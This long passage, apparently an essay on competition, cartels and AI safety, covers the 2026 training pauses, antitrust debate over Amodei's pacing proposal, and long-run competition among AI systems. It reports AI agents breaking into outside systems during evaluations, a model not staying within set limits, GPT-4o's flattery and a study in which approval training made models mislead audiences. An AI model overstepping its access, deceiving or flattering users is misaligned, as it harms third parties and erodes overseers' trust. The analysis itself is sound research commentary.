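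Critics disagreed about how much the old pledge was worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever its own arguments seem reasonable to it. He prefers this to breaking the promise silently. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the commitments in the first three rows and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision with whoever runs the company at the time.

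### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in 2026, although neither had a clear lead over the other. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It said in a 31 August post that it had paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and error.

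*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists further incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in which their models broke into or probed outside systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, these systems included American and Australian government websites. On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards.

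Two weeks without training would ruin a firm that had to sell at cost to survive, so these companies evidently have some slack, whether from profits, patient investors or a lead over rivals. A company three months ahead loses less than a sixth of its lead by pausing for two weeks. But slack alone doesn't explain the timing well, because the companies presumably had as much of it in June, before the incidents, as in August.

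The incidents did make it riskier to carry on. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, and Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Fear of liability therefore fits the timing well, as does concern for reputation, since the public now knew about the break-ins. Commercial self-interest may have been enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their systems. In Tsoy's terms, accidents had become expensive for the company itself, so competition for customers gave it a reason to prevent them.

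Genuine concern may also have played a part, though outsiders can't easily tell it from prudence. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, OpenAI put its schedule ahead of these warnings until the harm became public, which suggests that concern alone was not enough. The pressure to release on time could have come from rivals, but impatient managers and investors can also create it at a company with no rivals.

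OpenAI's rivals may even have made its September pause commercially less risky. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed, which gave OpenAI some reason to hope that others would not rush ahead. A better test of restraint would be for a company that has had no accident to pause for a long time while its rivals keep releasing models, and none of these episodes comes close to that.

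### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit, partly so that it would not have to put investors first. In 2019 the non-profit set up a subsidiary, which it controlled, that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. For the first investors, the cap was a hundred times their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares.

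A cap on returns can put investors off even if it looks generous. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million and thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of growing 300-fold and a 99 per cent chance of being lost. She can expect $3 million back on average without a cap, but only $1 million if returns are capped at 100 times her investment, which pays her nothing for the risk. If a rival company offers the same odds without a cap, she will invest there.

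On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company and formal control through the power to appoint its board, but gave up its claim to all returns above the old cap.

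Dewatripont and Tirole expect non-profits to behave much like profit-seeking firms when competition for customers is fierce. Competition for capital had a similar effect on OpenAI, though it was not the only cause. Training large models is expensive even for a company with no rivals, although such a company could go more slowly and pay for more of the work from its profits. OpenAI's employees also stood to gain from ordinary shares. The law preserved some safeguards that competition might have removed. OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It also agreed with California's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

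That agreement gives the directors a legal right to use whatever slack the company has for safety, but it does not create any. If a delay leaves the company short of money, directors who care only about the mission may still decide that the mission requires a release.

A stock-market listing could increase the pressure on AI companies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one, and by August 2026 the Business Times was describing OpenAI as heading for one too. A listed company's share price can fall the day it announces a pause, and managers paid largely in shares lose money when it does. They might talk up their shares, as executives did in Shleifer's example from the technology bubble. But a listed company has to tell its shareholders about serious risks, and they can sue if it hides them. A listing also brings in money that investors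 cannot withdraw, since they can only sell their shares to someone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have arrangements that limit shareholders' influence. OpenAI has its foundation, and Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Giroud and Mueller's study of American takeover laws suggests that protection from shareholders matters less where rivals are strong, so even a board that nobody can dismiss may have to match a competitor's release date.

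### Advertising and flattery

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and that the money would help more people use it. In the same month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that when a user mentions that she can't sleep, a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to steer her towards a purchase, when she might need to talk about stress.

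OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, while Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so promising not to show advertisements cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI. Anthropic also used the promise as a selling point, in Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots with advertisements. To that extent, customers pay for this value, and competition gave people who dislike advertising an alternative. Competition helps less with people who need a lot of free use. It also does not explain why companies sell advertising in the first place, since Google sold plenty of it when it had no serious competitor in search. Anthropic left open the possibility of reconsidering its promise and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

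Flattery is harder for customers to punish because many of them like it at the time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

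Each thumbs-up rating measured what a person wanted in one conversation. The complaints came from people who had seen the pattern and did not want an adviser like that. OpenAI responded to them quickly, perhaps because they could leave for another chatbot, and perhaps also because the press coverage was embarrassing. A monopolist that trained its model on the same ratings would have made the same mistake, but it might have been slower to correct it.

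### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) studied this kind of training experimentally in *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, each of whom compared two versions of every message and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience had preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts about the messages. They instructed the models to be truthful.

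They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each task, and had a stronger model judge whether each message misrepresented its source. The table gives the second method's results, with the judge's percentages converted to message counts.

| Task and model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
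|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 9 | 13 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 27 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 58 | 74 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 52 | 66 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 49 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 80 | 57 |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Training also made campaign statements more populist and social media posts somewhat more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour.

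Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, but in the sales task the increase was only four pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The large rise for Qwen on social media is unlikely to be chance. Llama became more truthful on social media even as it won more readers. El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was, because they pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception from a different training run. The run with the bigger gain in sales had only 5.7 per cent more deception.

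The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people an age, sex, income and education instead of a biography, misleading sales pitches and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. People who checked 20 sales pitches agreed with the judge on about 18 of them, but a check that small could miss errors common enough to matter when only two or three pitches in a hundred are misleading.

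El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. The training made the pitches more appealing to people, but the experiment didn't test whether people would keep buying from a seller who misled them, because nobody received the watch case and found that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

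El and Zou's experiment is weak evidence on whether competition or monopoly is better, because the number of rivals never changed. They compared models before and after training to win approval, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its model the same way. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of optimisation pressure, whatever its source. A model that learns only from whether people say yes may learn to mislead them, even if nobody wants it to and its instructions forbid it.

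When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models for the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They met no similar barrier for the sales or social media tasks. A developer that supplies many competing campaigns can hold them all to a rule that none would want to adopt alone. But a campaign that dislikes the rule can use an open model instead, as El and Zou did for their main experiments.

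## Agreements among rivals to protect a shared value

Many people who favour competition would still let rivals agree to limit it when it erodes something they all value. For example, a hundred hinge-makers could agree to fit guards. In 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for the law to allow a similar agreement about the speed of AI development. Whether such an agreement protects anything depends on what the firms would have done without it. There is also a risk of price-fixing, because firms that meet to discuss guards can also discuss prices.

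### Two companies and a safety test

Suppose two AI developers each have a new model ready. Each can release it at once or first spend three months and £10 million testing it for catastrophic flaws. If both do the same thing, each makes £80 million before the cost of testing. A company that tests while its rival releases loses £30 million of business to the rival. Each company's owners would also pay £50 million to remove the danger, which disappears only if both companies test. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the owners in millions of pounds, with the first company's figure first.

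| | Second company tests | Second company releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| First company tests | 120, 120 | 40, 110 |
| First company releases at once | 110, 40 | 80, 80 |

If the second company tests, the first gets 120 by testing and 110 by releasing at once, so it tests. If the second releases at once, the first gets 40 by testing and 80 by releasing at once, so it releases too. So each will test only if it expects the other to. They might both be releasing untested models even though both would prefer that they both test. Talking, with some way to check on each other, could be enough to change that.

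A conversation won't be enough if the owners care less about safety. If they value it at £30 million, testing is worth £100 million to each company when both do it, compared with £80 million when neither does. But breaking the agreement while the other company kept it would be worth £110 million. A fine of more than £10 million for releasing an untested model would make each company test as long as the other did, and a fine of more than £40 million would make it test even if the other didn't. Somebody has to impose the fine, though, and courts do not enforce agreements that break competition law. Owners who value safety at less than £10 million would not want the agreement.

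If a third developer that never signed the agreement released untested models, the other two would have paid for their tests and lost customers without removing the danger.

### When customers already pay for the value

While they competed, the two developers had no reason to test, because their customers did not care about testing. When customers do care about a value, an agreement between rivals can protect it less well than competition would.

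Suppose two egg farms supply a town whose shoppers will pay more for eggs from roomier sheds. These sheds cost a farm £10 a week. If only one farm builds them, it earns an extra £16 a week before paying for them, including £10 from customers it takes from its neighbour. If both build, neither takes customers from the other, so each earns an extra £6 and is £4 worse off after paying for the sheds. As rivals, they both build anyway, because a farm that held out while the other built would lose £10. If the law let them decide together, they would agree to keep their existing sheds.

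Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel reached this result in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017). Competition authorities had been considering whether to let firms coordinate on sustainability as long as they still competed on price. In the paper's model, customers value sustainable products, and firms first choose how much to invest in sustainability, then set prices or output. Firms that coordinate only their investments invest less than they would as rivals, and consumers are worse off. As with Tsoy's travel agencies, part of what each firm gains by investing comes at its rivals' expense.

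In the same model, firms invest more in sustainability when they compete on it but coordinate their prices or output, because each customer they win brings a larger profit. Consumers may even gain overall when the products are close substitutes and sustainability is cheap to improve. American airlines behaved somewhat like this when regulators kept their fares high and they competed on service.

In this model, a competition authority that wanted more humane eggs would therefore do better to let producers fix prices but forbid them to discuss sheds, though few authorities would dare to do this. The result also depends on customers being willing to pay for roomier sheds. If they aren't, competition would not produce any, and an agreement could hardly make things worse. Firms will usually know better than the authority whether their customers would pay.

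### Chickens and diesel cars

In January 2015 the Dutch competition authority concluded that an agreement called the "Chicken of Tomorrow" broke competition law. Supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had planned to take ordinary chicken off Dutch supermarket shelves by 2020 and replace it with slower-growing birds that had slightly more room. The authority surveyed shoppers and found that they would pay 82 cents more for a kilo of the new chicken, 68 cents of it for the animals' welfare and 14 for the environment. It estimated the extra cost at €1.46 a kilo, so it ruled against the agreement because shoppers would have lost 64 cents on every kilo.

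The survey measured the value of a chicken's comfort only by what shoppers would pay for it. That is a strange test to anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters in itself, and a parliament that banned the old sheds would not have to apply it. But the decision did not leave the birds worse off in the way its critics had feared. In 2020 the authority reported that chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets had surpassed the proposed standard without any agreement. Campaigners had been shaming individual supermarkets for years, and each chain had its own reason to respond. Under the agreement, the chains might have stopped at its standard.

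On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can remove most of their nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a bigger tank lets a car clean more thoroughly between refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should go on one filling. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean better than the law required and had agreed not to compete by doing so. Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others.

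Each company could lawfully have decided on its own to do no more than the legal minimum. The Commission punished the companies for assuring one another that none would do better, an assurance the two egg farmers would also have wanted from each other. It allowed some of what the engineers had discussed, such as standardising the filler neck so that any pump would fit any car.

The chicken agreement would have raised a standard, while the car agreement kept one low. An agreement to slow the development of AI is harder to classify, because it would make people safer but give them a worse product for a while.

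### Amodei's request

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

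Amodei wants the companies to remain rivals. He hopes that slowing down together (the top left corner of the table) would give them time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial position. He also thinks that competition can spread good practice. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this but points out, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think it wants praised.

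Only the second step needs legal help. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, the companies might limit the computing power they use for training, the way they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself would have to pass certain tests before its developer took it further. Amodei called some of this "legally challenging", and a Reuters report in The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

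Amodei's forecast that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet also drew criticism. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safeguards for the July test, and that Amodei does not explain how he got from that test to his forecast. Anyone who doubts the forecast has less reason to accept the risks of an agreement.

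### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, which the Supreme Court reads as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

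The table draws on Holland & Knight and on an analysis published by Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms.

| What AI developers do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Share details of an attack, a flaw or a defence | Unlikely to cause concern |
| Test models or do safety research jointly | Rule of reason |
| Set common technical standards | Rule of reason, with attention to firms left out |
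| Limit training or coordinate release dates | Possibly illegal in itself |

The first row rests largely on an April 2014 cybersecurity statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies said that firms that properly share technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways of stopping it, are unlikely to have trouble with competition law. The statement does not cover exchanges about prices, output, costs or business plans.

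Suppose one developer discovers a trick that gets chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent, and warns its rival. Both fix their models. Neither has learned the other's release dates or prices, so they compete as hard as before. But if they agree not to release new models before June, customers who could have had a better one in March have to wait. Even telling each other their release dates could cause some of this harm, because a company that knows its rival won't release a model until June has less reason to hurry.

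Under American antitrust law, rivals may not be able to defend an agreement on the grounds that it protects safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves safety along with everything else that buyers bargain over. Economists still disagree about whether it does. One of the anonymous antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent officials from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition at all.

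Many who say no waiver is necessary are thinking of information-sharing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, pointed to the 2014 statement and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

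They are probably right about warnings and joint tests. An agreement on pace is different, and some companies seem to have wanted one. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk to each other. If Amodei wants this kind of exemption, his legal worry is well founded, but there is also good reason to worry about granting it.

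### Who would gain

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the best-known reply in September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that costly rules would keep new companies out while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other, moving an industry with several strong rivals closer to monopoly.

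Smaller companies had the same fear. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not be the ones to write the rules for such an important technology. Some lawmakers also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the request as a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

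Il Foglio describes the plan as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and wants the state to impose them on everyone else, which would turn a burden it already carries into an advantage. The newspaper uses a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for business. Il Foglio says Anthropic plays both roles, making a moral case for rules that would also benefit its business.

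The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the ban is a good idea, because a self-interested company can be right about a danger. Its motives are still a reason to look closely at who drafts the agreement, who can join, and whether it covers anything besides safety.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, began accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation for its own benefit, before anyone proposed a waiver. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports an early version of the charge. Sacks made it more specific after Amodei's second essay. According to the Korean site OhmyNews, he said that Anthropic was lobbying for a law covering any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the leading models take about 10²⁷. A start-up that adapted an open model trained with about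 a hundredth as many calculations as the leading ones would then presumably face the full set of rules. If Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, this is a strong objection to the threshold, but Congress could meet it by choosing a higher number. The objection has little bearing on whether rivals may make agreements.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted the plan for a different reason. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, buyers already punish unsafe products, so each company has a reason to wait until its model is ready. That is plausible for a model that deletes its owner's files, but much less so for one that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the stranger is not a customer and may never find out whose model did it.

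### From the defence bill to December

Earlier in the year, before Amodei wrote his essay, US senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were behind the proposal. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone.

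The bill was still unfinished at the start of December, so no exemption had become law through it. By then the public argument was about advanced chip sales to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a new majority will take up whatever the old one leaves unfinished.

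The Justice Department had a quicker option because it can issue guidance without Congress. Companies had lacked general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the department and the FTC took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. In September, Woodward said the department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. None seems to have appeared by early December.

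Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were still hoping for antitrust guidance in mid-November. They opposed a formal exemption, and one recalled that industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Several preferred a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. To get such a letter, companies must describe what they want to do, which a general exemption might not require.

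Letters and guidance bind only the officials who issue them, so private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses, and states can sue too. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over an alleged agreement among leading AI developers to slow progress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for a pacing agreement. A company would need a new statute to be safe from liability in every court.

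### A floor for every company

If Congress is to pass a statute anyway, it could require the precautions itself. A law that fined any company more than £40 million for releasing an untested model would make both developers in the example test. They would not have to trust each other or meet, and the law would also apply to any third company. Rivals may legally ask for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope to damage their competitors.

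Amodei agrees that regulation would work better than a voluntary agreement. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to his plan, quotes his September essay as calling regulation of all the leading American companies the most effective way to pace them, because it reaches those that would not cooperate. His second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, tests with audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development.

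*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals have to wait too. Shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, perhaps because investors thought a 14-day wait would do little harm to the business, or because they liked the idea of a law that slowed everyone else.

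Others want the government to set the pace directly. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a compulsory, temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models, leaving none for training better ones. Companies could still sell the models they had already built and compete on price.

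American lawmakers have mostly started with weaker measures. Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train such models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, notes that the lightest duties would fall on companies that only use other companies' AI tools, which partly addresses the concern about burdening small firms. None of these duties would stop a company from releasing a model early, so they would do little for the two developers in the table.

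A federal law can also lower standards if it replaces stricter state laws. The package that included the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it to override only the weaker state laws.

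Voluntary agreements, like rules, need someone to check that companies follow them. Zvi expects that a company determined to game its risk reports could do so. He also writes that developers have not given the embedded evaluators quite the access they were promised, because the developers have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic is paying one of the evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator with a contract that large has something to lose by being difficult. Having a regulator choose and pay the evaluators would avoid this conflict of interest.

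The German carmakers already had to meet a legal minimum, and they agreed among themselves not to exceed it. AI developers could do the same with a legal minimum for safety tests, especially if a waiver allowed them to discuss the tests in private. Competition law would therefore still be needed after a safety law had passed, to protect a company that wanted to test for six months, and advertise the fact, when the law required only three.

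An American minimum standard would not bind developers in China, just as an agreement between two companies does not bind a third that never signed. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers while the two governments negotiate. So far the governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

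## One controller or many over the long run

A treaty between two governments does not bind anyone who refuses to sign it, whereas a singleton would have nobody outside it. This difference could matter more over the very long run than it does in a market. When competition closes a factory that has guards on its presses, the owner keeps her convictions and can still vote for a law requiring guards. Some writers on the far future fear a harsher contest, between AI systems or the societies they run, in which anyone with an unprofitable value dies out or loses all influence, so that nobody who wanted such a law would remain to vote for it.

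### Evolution with nobody in charge

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom warns that competition could eliminate minds that enjoy music and friendship. He thinks people are complacent when they assume that, because evolution produced such creatures, more evolution would produce more of them. He imagines software minds that can copy themselves and become so plentiful that each earns only what it costs to run. A mind that spends time on jokes and love affairs earns less than one that always works, so it makes fewer copies, and eventually almost every mind works all the time.

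In another of his scenarios, nobody deliberately gives up anything pleasant. Minds save money by hiring specialised modules for one task after another, much as a firm hires an outside accountant. Eventually the modules trade with each other, and no complete, conscious person remains among them. The economy might be far more sophisticated than today's, but it would benefit nobody.

Bostrom also suggests why music and humour might stop being an advantage. They may have spread among our ancestors because they displayed health and intelligence, which were otherwise hard to judge. Software minds could let an auditor inspect them instead.

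The process could be slow but still complete. Suppose people who spend part of their income on things they love own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year. People who reinvest everything own the other 1 per cent and increase it by 3 per cent. After about 470 years each group owns half, and after another 470 the first group owns 1 per cent. Something similar may have happened when farming spread. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than foragers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and farmers took over most of it.

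Bostrom's remedy is to change the incentives. In the example, a tax that cut the reinvestors' growth rate by one percentage point would stop the shift. But a country that imposed the tax alone would shrink relative to one that didn't, so Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy would work. That could mean a singleton, which might be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and argues that a good one would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers.

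In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe gives a version of the argument that does not depend on software minds. Rivals in a race skimp on safety because it slows them down, and they have the same reason to skimp on anything else that does. He calls this value erosion. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when one group gains an advantage, the others must adopt its methods or lose their resources to that group.

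He suggests that global competition may already be putting pressure on privacy, relative equality and, more surprisingly, non-monopolistic markets. A government that fears foreign rivals may well let its largest companies merge, so fierce competition between countries can create monopolies within them.

All of this assumes that the things people love put their owners at a competitive disadvantage. If a mind that rests and jokes does better work, as Owen's mill-hands apparently did, selection will favour rest and humour. Bostrom's scenarios describe what could happen if such a mind does worse, but nobody has observed competition between software minds for long enough to say which is more likely.

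### What a treaty can fix

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in July 2025 called *Can goodness compete?* He thinks writers on this subject, including Alexander in "Meditations on Moloch", often fail to separate two problems that have different solutions.

Carlsmith begins by granting that people will not be able to compete with sufficiently advanced AI as workers, but their values might still compete. When a parent hires a security guard for her children, the guard's labour serves the parent's values. An AI could likewise earn money for someone who no longer has any skill worth paying for. Carlsmith also sets aside the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue its owner's values, and asks whether good values would lose even if AIs did this perfectly.

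In some contests every party ends up worse off. One example is a race to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson analysed in the 1990s. Suppose two civilisations can divide 100 galaxies. If both travel slowly, each gets 50. A civilisation that rushes burns 30 galaxies' worth of resources as fuel. If only one rushes, it reaches 90 galaxies and keeps 60 after subtracting the fuel, while the other gets 10. If both rush, each reaches 50 and keeps 20. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither rushed.

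A treaty could fix this if each side could check the other's compliance. It could still work if one civilisation wanted its galaxies for art and the other for paperclips, because both want more galaxies to use. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such treaties, because everyone gains from them and better technology may make promises easier to keep and check.

Agreement helps much less when one side's values give it an advantage. Starting with an argument that this can't happen helps show when it could.

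### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takes its name from a mathematical argument about games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts her.

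Christiano imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all 100 parties can expect an equal share of the future, which gives people 99 per cent of it. He assumes that for any strategy the AI systems could use, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The influence they gain also has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals.

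In the example with growth rates, people who love music could keep their 99 per cent by reinvesting everything at 3 per cent, as their rivals do, and buying concert tickets once the contest was over. This works only if the contest ends and what they value can be postponed. A worker cannot postpone her leisure until the year 3000, for example, because she will not live that long.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that human error could be a problem. People may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI that respects its owner's wishes may also defer to the owner's mistakes. Christiano shared some of this worry, and thought people might hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Dai noted that if Christiano's assumption fails, it might make more sense to prevent dangerous AI systems from arising, either by gaining enough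 of an advantage to take over the world or by coordinating the world's governments.

### Locusts

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, and his main example is what he calls a locust. A locust wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, whereas a paperclip maximiser avoids wasting resources because it wants to turn them into paperclips. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. At 98 per cent of the speed of light, a ship needs about 102 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away, and a locust travelling 1 per cent faster would arrive about a million years earlier. A civilisation that wanted to live in galaxies couldn't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxies it was competing for.

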